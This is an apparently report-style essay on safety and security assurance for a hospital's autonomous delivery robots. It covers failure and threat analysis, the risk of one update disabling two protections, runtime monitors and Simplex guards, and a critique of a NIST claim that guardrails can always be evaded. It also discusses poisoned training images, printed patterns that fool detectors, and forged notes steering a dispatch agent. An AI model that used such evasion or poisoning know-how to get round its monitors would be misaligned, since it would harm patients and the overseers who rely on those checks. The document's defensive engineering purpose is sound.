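Many engineers would start the analysis from a list of parts. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which the US Department of Defense developed in the 1950s, they make a table of the ways each component can fail, what would happen, how serious it would be and, where possible, how often to expect it. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues extended the table to cover attacks, creating Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis (FMVEA).

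The analyst lists each component's threat modes as well as its failure modes, taking the threat modes from a checklist developed at Microsoft. An attacker might impersonate someone, tamper with data, deny having done something, reveal information, block a service or gain extra privileges. Schmittner and colleagues applied the method to an engine test stand in a factory, where an attacker could pose as one of the measuring devices.

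For the robots' scanner, one row of the table might describe dirt covering the window, and the next an intruder tampering with the stopping distance. In both rows, the result is that the robot hits someone. Engineers who already keep failure tables can add rows like these without learning a new method, and each row identifies a part that somebody is responsible for.

The scanner's rows and the detector's rows would be on different pages, and neither set would show that one stolen password could defeat both devices on the same night. A careful analyst might notice this when filling in the row for the update server. STPA makes the problem harder to overlook because the engineers have to draw arrows from the server to both devices.

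### What comparisons have found

Torkildson and colleagues compared the methods on Revolt, a three-metre model of an autonomous ship. They used FMVEA, then STPA with STPA-Sec, then CHASSIS. In CHASSIS, analysts describe how people are supposed to use a system and then how that could go wrong or be abused.

With FMVEA, the team found mostly failures of single components and attacks on them, such as a lost connection or a jammed signal. With STPA and STPA-Sec, it found more hazards that arise from interactions between components or people. In one, an operator sets a route while the dock is refusing permission because other ships are leaving. CHASSIS was useful for finding actions taken in the wrong order, but it relies more on the analyst's judgement.

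The comparison is less favourable to STPA than it looks. Torkildson and colleagues concentrated their FMVEA analysis on a single component, the boat's embedded computer, so the analysis was likely to find single-component problems. They also used FMVEA first, without two earlier analyses of the same boat to draw on. They say that the methods need such different inputs that a direct comparison is difficult.

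There is little other evidence on joint analysis. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* (Carreras Guzman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found only a few empirical studies that compared joint methods. More researchers have compared the underlying safety methods. For example, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees, and *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods in a case study. But a manufacturer cannot tell from results on accidents which method is better at finding attacks.

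Torkildson and colleagues quote a 1999 warning by Eames and Moffett that a unified approach to safety and security might hide the conflicts between requirements that it is supposed to resolve. The manufacturer can reduce this danger by recording, for every protective measure, whether it helps, hinders or depends on a measure from the other team. A login on the robots' manual release would then be recorded as a hindrance, even if both teams had agreed to it.

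### What the analysis costs

STPA produces a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways, which makes 80 unsafe control actions. Each of those can have four types of cause, which makes 320 loss scenarios. If engineers spent 15 minutes on each scenario, the last step alone would take 80 hours.

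The earlier steps also take time. On the boat, drawing the control structure took 30 hours, while the first three FMVEA activities took 18 hours in total.

This kind of analysis can take little effort relative to its benefit. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and knowing about these from the start would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. That estimate comes from Google's own account and concerns reliability, not attacks.

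Language models can do some of the work of identifying hazards. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, say that developers of machine-learning products seldom use hazard analysis because it takes too long and requires expertise they lack. The researchers tried a modified version of STPA on an assistant that recommends hiking trails. With the help of a language model, they listed 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50.

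This makes generating ideas take almost no effort, but somebody still has to judge them. Reading 1,159 hazards at a minute each takes about 19 hours. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also report that in two earlier attempts to use language models for STPA, at most about half of the output was correct.

With only two security engineers, the manufacturer should probably use STPA to analyse injuries first, and late deliveries and leaked records afterwards. Mylius notes that this still requires a complete control structure, but the engineers only need to follow up the unsafe commands that could injure someone. They can use failure tables for individual parts they already have data on, such as the brakes.

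### One update that defeats both protections

STPA can show that one update reaches both the detector and the scanner, but not how much that matters. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much it could matter.

Suppose the manufacturer allows one harmful contact (a bruise or worse) per million robot-hours. The fleet works 400,000 hours a year, so the limit is 0.4 harmful contacts a year. If one contact in four causes an injury, this matches the hospital's limit of one injury in ten years.

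A robot has a dangerous encounter, in which it will hit someone unless the detector or the scanner works, once every ten hours. (This is far less often than robots simply meet people, because most people step aside.) The detector misses one person in 1,000, and the scanner independently fails one time in 1,000. The expected number of harmful contacts from accidents is then

400,000 × 0.1 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.04 a year,

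which is a tenth of the limit. A safety team that looked only at accidents would be satisfied.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an intruder sends out an update that disables both protections, and that the fleet works 1,000 robot-hours before anyone finds out. With no protection, every dangerous encounter ends in a contact, so one compromise causes 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 contacts. At a 1% chance a year, that adds an expected 1.0 contacts a year. The total is 1.04, more than twice the limit, and nearly all of it comes from an event that the accident figures leave out.

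The manufacturer could reduce the number of contacts by detecting the compromise sooner. If detection took only 50 robot-hours, one compromise would cause five contacts and add 0.05 expected contacts a year. Or the manufacturer could build the scanner so that updates cannot reach it. The scanner would still stop the robot in 999 of every 1,000 dangerous encounters, so 1,000 robot-hours with a disabled detector would cause 0.1 contacts and add 0.001 a year.

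| Design | Contacts per compromise | Yearly total at a 0.1% chance | At 1% | At 5% | Yearly chance at which the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates reach both, detection after 1,000 robot-hours | 100 | 0.14 | 1.04 | 5.04 | 0.36% |
| Updates reach both, detection after 50 robot-hours | 5 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 7.2% |
| Updates cannot reach the scanner, detection after 1,000 robot-hours | 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.045 | None: the total is 0.14 even at 100% |

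The last column comes from dividing the room left under the limit, 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, by the number of contacts per compromise.

The fleet works about 1,100 robot-hours a day, so 1,000 robot-hours is about 22 hours of clock time, and 50 robot-hours is just over an hour. Staff would surely notice well before the hundredth contact in a day. But a cautious attacker could make the protections fail only occasionally. If the doctored software ignored one person in 50 and nobody found it for six or seven weeks, it would cause the same 100 contacts.

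An attacker might also choose a busy period. If dangerous encounters were three times as common during the attack, the original design would fail the limit at a yearly chance of attack of only 0.12%.

The average also does not show how the harm is spread over time. At a 1% chance, the hospital would most likely go decades without an attack and then have 100 people hit in a short time. Many people would consider that worse than one contact a year for a century, so the hospital could set a second limit on the number of people any single event may harm, however unlikely it is.

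### Can anyone estimate the chance of an attack?

The manufacturer could try to show from experience that the yearly chance of a compromise is below 0.36%. To be 95% confident, it would need about 830 fleet-years without a compromise, such as 83 hospitals over ten years. This calculation assumes that the threat from attackers stays the same and that the fleets are independent. If the hospitals all received updates from the same server, one intrusion could reach them all, and the record would provide much less evidence than 830 independent fleet-years.

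FMVEA replaces the missing data with a score. The analyst rates four things from 1 to 3 and adds the ratings: the attacker's motivation, the attacker's capabilities, how easy the system is to reach, and how familiar its technology is. The robots might score 2 on each, for a total of 8 out of 12. The score can help the security team decide what to look at first, but the manufacturer cannot tell from an 8 whether the yearly chance is 0.1%, where the original design passes, or 5%, where it fails badly.

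Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has calibrated the scores against failure probabilities, that the scores depend on an assumption about how often attacks happen, and that analysts should not use them as valid numbers in a quantitative analysis. They hope that better data will come from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to attract attackers. In one experiment by the security company Trend Micro, three industrial decoys drew 39 attacks in 28 days. Such counts help show how much interest attackers take in these systems. To estimate the chance that someone takes over the robots' update server, the manufacturer would also need to know how many attackers would choose a hospital and how many would succeed.

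Mylius, writing about frontier AI, argues that qualitative expert judgement may be the most suitable method where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe, because quantitative methods can fail for events without precedent. This argument has some force for the robots too, because readers can mistake a figure such as 1% for a measurement once it is in a spreadsheet. The security engineers who supplied the figure may be the only people who remember that it was a guess.

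Leaving out numbers altogether is also a problem, because the manufacturer still has to judge how likely an attack is when deciding whether an isolated scanner is worth the money. The AI Act also defines risk partly in terms of probability, so a risk assessment without any discussion of probability would be hard to defend.

A reasonable compromise is for the engineers to work out how likely an attack would have to be for the design to fail, then ask whether there are good reasons to believe the real chance is lower. This needs less precision than estimating the chance itself. For the original design, they would have to argue that an intruder will take over the fleet's updates less than once in about 280 years, and nobody could honestly claim to know that. If a takeover is detected within 50 robot-hours, they would only have to argue that it will happen less than once in about 14 years. Strong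 controls on the server might support that claim, though experts could still disagree.

With the isolated scanner, the manufacturer can assume that a compromise happens every year and still meet the limit. The argument then depends on whether updates can reach the scanner. Engineers can investigate this by examining the wiring, trying to change the settings over the network, and checking what a technician can do with a laptop, but they may still be wrong. If one compromise in ten did reach the scanner, a 1% yearly chance of compromise would add 0.1 contacts a year, and the fleet would remain within the limit at 0.14, but a 5% chance would put it over the limit.

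Isolation moves much of the uncertainty from the behaviour of unknown attackers to a design that the engineers can inspect, which is usually worthwhile. Where the manufacturer cannot isolate a protection, it can reduce the damage instead, for example with a mechanical governor that keeps the robots too slow to do much harm on contact. If it can do neither, it should say in the assurance case that it does not know whether the fleet meets the limit under attack, and the hospital should decide whether to run the robots knowing this.

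## Designing the system to withstand attack and recover

Once the joint analysis has shown which protections an intruder could reach, the manufacturer has to design robots that stay safe and keep delivering medicines after somebody breaks in. In *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (2021), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues set the goals of anticipating, withstanding, recovering from and adapting to attacks. They expect attackers to get past even good outer defences, so they recommend defending a system "from the inside out".

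### The four goals applied to the robots

The guidance is for computer systems in general, so the manufacturer has to work out what each goal means for a learned detector.

To anticipate an attack, the manufacturer decides in advance how far one intrusion can spread. For example, new detectors might arrive over the network, while the scanner's settings change only when a technician plugs a cable into the robot. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the way a supplier distributes updates is itself a risk, citing the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. The manufacturer could therefore send each new detector to ten robots for a day before sending it to the other 190. Ten robots work about 55 hours a day between them, compared with 1,100 for the fleet, so far fewer people would encounter a bad detector. An intruder could still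 get past this trial by writing a detector that behaves well for the first week.

To withstand an attack, the robots need an independent runtime check, such as the scanner. This is a component that monitors the AI while it runs and has its own sensor, processor and update path. Engineers can also count how often the scanner stops a robot for someone the detector did not report. On the invented figures from the common-cause calculation, the fleet has about 110 dangerous encounters a day, and an intact detector misses someone about once every nine days. A compromised detector that missed one person in 50 would miss about two a day. Staff would notice the change within days, provided the count comes from the scanner and not from a computer the intruder controls. They could then switch the fleet to its degraded mode, in which the robots move at walking pace and rely on the scanner alone.

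Recovery usually means a rollback, in which staff reinstall an earlier detector that engineers have verified. The manufacturer needs stored copies that the update server cannot alter, including at least one from before the attack. Suppose it releases a detector every month and keeps only the last three. If it discovers in June that somebody poisoned the training images in January, all three copies are suspect because they were released after the poisoning.

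Adapting the system takes the longest. After a poisoning attack, the engineers have to remove the attacker's images, which they can do only if they recorded where each image came from. They should then retrain from a model that was never trained on those images, because further training on clean images may not erase the planted fault. They also need to close the route the attacker used, or the next batch of images may be poisoned too.

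### Errors, safe failures and unsafe failures

Engineers can easily list measures like these without noticing that they all act at the same moment. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a model that helps them check. In it, a system is in one of four states: OK, error, safe failure or unsafe failure. An error is an incorrect internal state, and a failure is behaviour that departs from what the system should do. If the detector misses a patient, the robot's picture of the corridor is wrong, which is an error although nobody has been hurt yet. The error becomes a failure if the robot does not slow down.

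| Strategy | Change of state | Example on the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fault avoidance | Prevents the move from OK to error | Better training images |
| Fault tolerance | Error back to OK | The scanner slows the robot, which then carries on |
| Failure management | Error to safe failure, then back to OK | The robot parks in a bay until staff restore its software |
| Resilience | Unsafe failure back to OK | After a collision, the hospital treats the patient and the manufacturer changes the design |

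Bloomfield and Rushby use "resilience" only for the last row, while NIST's goals of withstanding and recovering cover the last three.

They rule out fault avoidance as the main strategy for AI because engineers cannot yet understand learned components well enough. Instead, they rely mainly on fault tolerance, with simpler components guarding the AI. This works only where engineers have defined safety precisely enough to recognise an error. For example, "the robot can stop within the distance it can see is clear" is precise enough. It is much harder to write a rule that recognises when the dispatch agent has chosen the wrong ward to serve first.

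Many guards need AI themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to perceive other vehicles, and usually does so with machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of guards, where the first may use some machine learning and the last is conventionally engineered. The hospital's problem is easier because the scanner only has to measure distance.

They also warn that resilience does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail, since these may be unable to recover from an unsafe state. For such systems, they suggest using resilience techniques to detect near misses early. The number of people whom only the scanner noticed is one measure of near misses.

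The model was designed for faults, but an intruder can cause an error and block recovery at the same time, which random faults rarely do. For each row of the table, the manufacturer should therefore ask whether one stolen password could defeat both that row's measure and the next row's.

### A simple controller that can take over

Simplex, devised by Lui Sha, is a well-known way to build a guard. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, explains that the design pairs a capable controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. The capable controller normally runs the system. A monitor watches it and hands control to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe state.

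A later version, Perception Simplex, applies this to detecting obstacles. A learned system perceives the road and plans the route, while a conventional program groups laser measurements into objects. Engineers can prove that the program will detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. They can use this condition to calculate a maximum safe speed.

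The robots could use the same reasoning, here with invented figures. Suppose the scanner is certain to detect anything taller than 10 cm plus 2 cm for every metre of distance. It will then detect the 14 cm high leg of a person sitting on the floor from 2 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walk, a robot that reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.9 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs 3 metres, which is too far. Walking pace is therefore roughly the fastest speed at which the scanner can protect that person without the detector.

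Perception Simplex can only respond by stopping the vehicle, which makes it overcautious even when the learned system is working. In Synergistic Simplex, the safety layer first reports which limit the learned system's plan would break and requests another plan. If the new plan passes the check, the vehicle follows it; otherwise, the safety layer takes over.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the result is always a safe action, given three assumptions. The first is that the check never approves an unsafe action. The second is that the vehicle starts in a state from which a safe action exists, and that each safe action leads to another such state. The third is that the safety software operates within its stated limits. The proof is short because the vehicle can only follow the first plan, the revised plan or the safety layer's own action, and each is safe by assumption.

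The second assumption is the hard one to meet in a hospital, because stopping in front of an operating theatre may not be safe. The manufacturer could make it true by forbidding a robot to enter the space in front of the doors until the scanner shows that the robot can leave on the other side. Even then, somebody might step in the robot's way and force it to stop there.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using machine learning outputs, because the layer could inherit their mistakes. Bansal and colleagues argue that some outputs are acceptable. Lane detection, for example, neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, so a mistake in one does not spread to the other. This independence is a reasonable test for accidental faults, but an intruder at the update server could corrupt both at once, and a diagram of the data flow between them would not show that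 shared link. A manufacturer that uses this design should add update paths to the diagram.

### NIST's proof about guardrails

Developers of language models rely heavily on guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2026) gives what he presents as a proof that no finite set of guardrails can be robust against every attack. NIST announced the proof in June 2026 as support for moving from a "one and done" approach to continuous monitoring and updating.

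Vassilev's 2025 preprint begins with a hypothetical system that accepts text of any length and has a policy that blocks some prompts. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless remark about the weather in front. A "checker" receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

He chooses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

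Suppose the checker could accept a proof that outputting a particular prompt takes a program of more than *n* bits. A program could then search through every prompt and every proof until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt. Storing *n* in the program takes only about log₂ *n* bits, which is 20 bits if *n* is a million. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, then a 10,020-bit program has output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so for large enough *n* the checker can never accept such a proof, even though the statement is often true. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth.

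Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will evade any policy. The conclusion is plausible, but the proof does not seem to establish it. The proof shows that the checker cannot prove a fact about the length of programs, not that it cannot determine whether a prompt is harmful. The prompts in the argument are also ones that the policy already blocks. A filter can reject a prompt without any information about the shortest program that outputs it. For example, a filter that rejected every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it.

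The version for real systems, which limit prompt length, has a further weakness. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept that statement, but the checker is correct not to accept it.

Other parts of the preprint support his conclusion better. He cites a large public competition in which attacks on AI agents through their prompts almost always succeeded. He also explains why filters struggle with ordinary language. For example, a request to "show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, an academic or a thief.

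Even if the proof were sound, it would not show how often attacks succeed, how much they cost, or that monitoring works. Vassilev proposes three measures: red teams that search for new attacks, continuous updates to the guardrails, and operational resilience that limits the damage and restores service quickly. The aim is to make an attack cost more than attackers can afford. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, likewise call absolute security neither achievable nor economically sustainable. These positions are sensible, but they rest on experience and economics rather than on Gödel's theorems.

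The theorem concerns systems that hold information someone could extract by prompting, so it is more relevant to a dispatch agent that reads delivery notes than to the robots' person detector, on which it has little bearing. The manufacturer should assume that a forged note will sometimes get past the filter, and restrict what the agent can do. If a trolley of controlled drugs opens only with a pharmacist's key, and the agent has no connection to the scanner's settings, the robots do not have to recognise every malicious sentence.

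### Measuring service during an attack

To compare designs, the manufacturer needs a measure of how well the service holds up. Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, define functionality, *F*(*t*), as the rate at which a system accomplishes its mission at time *t*. For the robots, it could be deliveries per hour. A common measure of resilience is average functionality during the incident divided by normal functionality, *F*ₙ:

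resilience = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *F*(*t*) d*t* ÷ *F*ₙ

Suppose an intruder gets into the update server at midnight. In the first plan, the robots keep working at walking pace, providing 40% of normal service for 6 hours and 80% for the next 18 as staff reorganise the routes. The score for the day is (0.4 × 6 + 0.8 × 18) ÷ 24, or 70%. In the second plan, the robots stop for 12 hours and then return to normal, which gives (0 × 12 + 1 × 12) ÷ 24, or 50%. If the fleet normally makes 100 deliveries an hour, the first plan delivers 1,680 items and the second 1,200.

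The score counts deliveries but not injuries. By the earlier figures, the scanner alone would allow one harmful contact every 10,000 robot-hours, 100 times the limit. Running the robots at walking pace would give people more time to step aside and shorten the stopping distance, but it would have to make dangerous encounters 100 times rarer to meet the limit. If tests show that it does, the hospital should choose the first plan. Otherwise, it should stop the robots and accept the lower score.

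Even if the limit is a yearly average, nobody can guarantee that the fleet will stay within it, because an intruder can influence how often the robots enter the degraded mode. Each day at walking pace adds 0.11 expected contacts, and the fleet has 0.36 to spare each year, so about three such days would use up the margin. The patients in the corridor on those days would also face far more risk than the hospital had agreed to.

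An average also doesn't show when the service was lost. In the first plan, the worst six hours might include the morning medicines, and in the second, some patients might wait 12 hours. The hospital should therefore set an hourly minimum for urgent medicines as well as a daily score. It also has to decide what to count. *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (Kott, 2021) describes quantifying functionality as a problem that still needs research. The hospital could give medicines a weight of 0.8 and meals and linen 0.1 each. A fleet that delivered every medicine and nothing else would then score 80%, even if medicines made up only a third of its trips.

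Kott and colleagues object that the average reveals little about the contest between the attack and the defence. They model the two separately, with the attack destroying a share *M* of the remaining functionality per hour and the defence restoring a share *B* of what is missing. If *M* and *B* stay constant, service settles at *B*/(*M* + *B*) of normal, which is 75% when *M* = 0.2 and *B* = 0.6. A hospital that monitored only its deliveries might mistake a steady 75% for a partial recovery, although the intruder would still be inside and doing as much damage as before.

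### Two experiments in simulation

*RobResilience* (Imrell, Miotto and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that decides during an attack whether a robot should continue its task. The robot was a simulated PR2, a wheeled service robot with two arms, which drove to a target or moved a water bottle between tables. The program checks whether the attack has hit a device that the task requires, and whether a performance score has fallen below a threshold. If either has happened, it looks for devices it can restore. If restoring them would not be enough, the robot halts.

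The score starts at 1 and falls exponentially as the attack reaches more devices. In one scenario, the attack stopped both arms while the robot was driving. The robot did not need its arms to drive, but it halted because the score fell to 0.67, below the threshold of 0.72. When the program could restore one arm, the score recovered to about 0.81 and the robot finished its task. In a more serious scenario, the attack slowed one arm and the left wheels, which the task required. When the program restored the wheels, the robot finished 1.8 seconds (9%) late. When the program could not restore them, the robot halted because the rules do not allow it to continue without a required device. In one case, it halted even though the score was 0.86, above the threshold of 0.8.

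The robot finished in three of the eight scenarios and halted in four. In the eighth, the attack hit six devices, and the result is a halt in the paper's summary table but a finish in its text.

The experiment shows that the program mostly follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules are good. According to the text, an attack on both arms left the score at about 0.93 when each lost arm carried a small penalty, and the robot finished. With a penalty five times as large, it halted. The researchers set the penalty in a configuration file, and their choice determined whether the robot finished or halted after the same attack. A hospital would need evidence from real robots to choose the penalty.

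The simulation also leaves out much of what makes recovery difficult. The program detected every attack, its repairs always worked, and the attacker could not interfere with the program itself. The attacks were messages, such as an instruction to stop the left wheels, not real intrusions. Imrell and colleagues consider perfect detection the most urgent simplification to remove. The experiment also treats every halt as safe, which matters at least as much for the hospital.

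In the other experiment, *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) compared five automated defences of an office network in CybORG, a simulator in which software agents attack and defend a network. Three of the defences used reinforcement learning. The attacker tried to disrupt three servers that ran a payroll service.

| Defence | Average successful disruptions over 100 simulated attacks |
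|---|---|
| Watches the network but does nothing | 964 |
| Restores machines that run suspicious processes | 837 |
| Learned defence | 99 |
| Learned defence that must clean up a compromised machine as soon as it finds one | 29 |
| The same, with decoy services to distract the attacker | 2 |

Cadet and colleagues also calculated a "resilience drop" for each period of an attack. They multiplied each disruption by a server-specific penalty, weighted the results for confidentiality, availability and integrity, and divided by the worst possible result. The defences ranked in the same order on five network layouts, each tested with 100 attacks. But averaging hid some bad cases. Of 100 attacks against the plain learned defence, 16 caused a peak drop of about 0.4, twice the peak of the average.

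The difference between 29 and 2 is a good reason to try decoys, but it does not predict how well they would work against a human attacker. The attacker in the test was a fixed program that took the shortest path to the servers, whereas a person might learn to recognise a decoy. The two weakest defences were also simple baselines, so the gap between 964 and 2 exaggerates what a company with competent security staff would gain. Restarting a payroll server puts nobody in physical danger, so the results may not apply to systems where a restart could injure someone.

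The manufacturer could set up a decoy update server that no robot uses. This would also help with a dilemma that Li and Zhu describe. Cutting off an intruder at once limits the damage but reveals that the defenders have noticed, while watching for longer may show what the intruder wants. Because there are patients in the corridors, the engineers should immediately isolate any robot the intruder reaches and watch the intruder on the decoy instead.

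### How recovery plans fail

Most failures of a recovery plan come from something the plan takes for granted. The manufacturer can test for these before an attack.

| Failure | How it could happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The fallback shares the compromised component | The walking-pace software comes from the same update server as the detector | Give testers control of the server and ask them to change the fallback |
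| The rollback restores a poisoned model | The engineers trained every stored version after the poisoning | Trace the training images of each stored version and test it for the planted fault |
| The rollback restores an old weakness | An earlier detector misses people who wear a known printed pattern | Repeat all known attacks before reinstalling it |
| The monitor trusts the intruder | A compromised robot reports the correct version number | Compare it with a reading that the main computer cannot alter |
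| The attacker exploits the degraded mode | False alarms keep the fleet at walking pace for weeks | Trigger repeated alarms and see when staff start to ignore them |
| The safe state is unsafe | Every robot halts at once, some of them in doorways | Trigger the shutdown at random moments |
| Nobody can carry out the plan | The night shift has no porters, the problem Shelby found with documented fallbacks in finance | Hold a drill at night without warning |
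| The intruder comes back | Staff install a clean detector but leave the stolen password valid | Repeat the original attack before the robots return to full speed |

Separate tests can still miss failures that occur together, so the hospital should also hold a full drill about once a year. Testers would take over a copy of the update server and send a harmless marked file to some of the robots. Staff would have to notice the file, slow the fleet, restore the verified detector and keep medicines moving. The hospital could time each step and plot actual hourly deliveries. The drill should begin with only a few robots, with observers beside them, because the fallback might not work.

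## Writing, reviewing and updating the joint assurance case

A recovery drill gives the manufacturer a record of what happened on one night. To use that record in a joint assurance case, the engineers have to state which claim it supports and how that claim relates to the safety of people in the corridors. They start from the broadest claim and divide it until each part is narrow enough to test.

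### The robots' argument from the top down

The top claim is about the fleet running in this hospital, not a robot in the factory. It uses two limits set by the hospital: at most 0.4 harmful contacts a year and an hourly minimum for urgent medicines. The outline uses the invented figures from the common-cause calculation and the design in which updates cannot reach the scanner.

- **Top claim:** For as long as it is in service, the fleet delivers urgent medicines on time and causes no more than 0.4 harmful contacts a year.
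    - **Claim 1:** In normal use, accidents cause no more than 0.04 harmful contacts a year.
        - 1.1: The detector misses no more than 1 person in 1,000. *Evidence: trials in the corridors.*
        - 1.2: The scanner fails in no more than 1 dangerous encounter in 1,000. *Evidence: braking tests and failure data.*
        - 1.3: The detector and scanner fail independently. *Evidence: separate sensors, processors and power supplies; joint tests in glare and dust.*
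    - **Claim 2:** The specified attacks add no more than 0.1 harmful contacts a year.
        - 2.1: The list of attacks is complete enough. *Evidence: the STPA-Sec analysis and a second group's attempt to find what it missed.*
        - 2.2: An intruder at the update server cannot change the scanner or brakes. *Evidence: wiring inspection and attempted changes over the network.*
        - 2.3: Printed patterns that fool the detector do not fool the scanner. *Evidence: tests with known patterns.*
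    - **Claim 3:** Degraded operation and recovery add no more than 0.2 harmful contacts a year, and urgent medicines still arrive.
        - 3.1: Robots at walking pace stay within this share. *Evidence: counts of dangerous encounters at that speed.*
        - 3.2: Staff can keep medicines moving and restore a clean detector. *Evidence: drills, including one at night.*
    - **Claim 4:** Claims 1 to 3 stay true after changes.
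        - 4.1: Every robot runs the versions that the engineers tested. *Evidence: signature checks and independent version readings.*
        - 4.2: Engineers reopen the affected claims after each change. *Evidence: change records and dated test results.*

The shares add up to 0.34, which leaves 0.06 a year for attacks that are not on the list. Nobody can show that 0.06 is enough, so the hospital has to accept that risk explicitly. The share for degraded operation is also tight. It covers less than two days a year of running on the scanner alone, unless walking pace makes dangerous encounters rarer.

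An attack that nobody has noticed belongs under claim 2, even though the robots are still moving at full speed and their use looks normal to the hospital's staff.

The engineers can specify the attacks using the nuclear industry's idea of a "design basis threat". Bloomfield and Rushby explain that nuclear engineers define justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, because they cannot analyse every possible event. For the robots, the worst case might be an intruder who controls the update server for a day and has a technician's password, but cannot touch a robot. Unlike a list of known techniques, a description like this covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that it may be difficult to find a set of events that covers an AI application adequately.

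### Where security belongs in the argument

Claim 1.2, for example, is that the scanner fails in no more than one dangerous encounter in 1,000. An intruder who shortens the stopping distance would make this claim false. The engineers could deal with that intruder in a separate security branch, in a defeater attached to claim 1.2, or in an assumption.

A separate branch, like claim 2, has an owner and its own evidence. It also suits a company with two teams, because the security engineers can revise their branch without redrawing the rest. But they might finish the branch without noticing which safety claims depend on it. Someone reading only claim 1.2 would see braking tests and failure data, but nothing to show that the claim also depends on a password.

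A defeater attaches a doubt to the claim it affects, as in "the scanner works at this rate, unless an intruder has shortened the stopping distance." The safety engineers then can't close claim 1.2 until somebody answers the doubt. But one stolen password could produce a dozen defeaters in different parts of the argument, and reviewers might deal with each separately without seeing the common cause.

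The engineers could also write, "We assume that the scanner's settings are the ones the manufacturer installed." The argument would then look finished, because nobody has to supply evidence for an assumption. In the original design, where updates could reach the scanner, a 1% yearly chance of a compromised update accounted for 1.0 of the 1.04 expected harmful contacts a year. The assumption would therefore remove 96% of the expected harm from the argument without reducing the actual risk.

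Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, warn that undocumented assumptions can create false confidence. They also found that deliberate attacks can defeat ordinary safety claims as well as security claims. For example, engineers may verify that a system's configuration is correct without considering that someone might sabotage it later.

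The best arrangement for the robots is a separate branch, linked to the safety claims by defeaters. The defeater on claim 1.2 would point to the evidence under claim 2.2. Assumptions are still useful for matters outside the manufacturer's control, such as the hospital keeping its corridors lit. Each assumption needs an owner, a way to notice when it stops being true, and a check that an attacker could not easily make it false.

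### Goal Structuring Notation and Assurance 2.0

An outline becomes hard to follow when one piece of evidence supports several claims. A diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which York's templates use, shows this more clearly. GSN calls claims "goals" and puts them in rectangles. The reasoning that divides them goes in parallelograms, and evidence goes in circles. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows run to context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished.

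An extension to GSN also lets engineers draw defeaters. A rebutting defeater argues that a claim is false, for example because a tester did change the scanner's settings from the server during a drill. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, the testers may have failed to change the settings only because they used an out-of-date copy of the server.

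Engineers can draw a bad argument neatly in GSN. Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby helped develop, is stricter about the reasoning itself. It allows five kinds of step:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe" becomes "no more than 0.4 harmful contacts a year".
- **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts, such as normal use, attack and recovery.
- **Calculation** derives one figure from others, such as the total of 0.34.
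- **Substitution** replaces a claim with another that supports it, for example a claim about patients with one about people in a test.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to a test report or other record.

At each step, the smaller claims must together guarantee the larger one. A "side-claim" gives the condition under which they do. For the robots' top claim, the side-claim is that the branches cover every state the fleet can be in. If the engineers had left out recovery, a reviewer could reject the side-claim without reading any test results.

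Bloomfield and Rushby also want each conclusion to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgement. Security claims rarely meet that standard, because a newly discovered attack is that kind of information. The method does, however, let engineers either refute a defeater or accept it as a residual risk. The robots' security branch will probably always have some residual risks, and the hospital should see a list of them.

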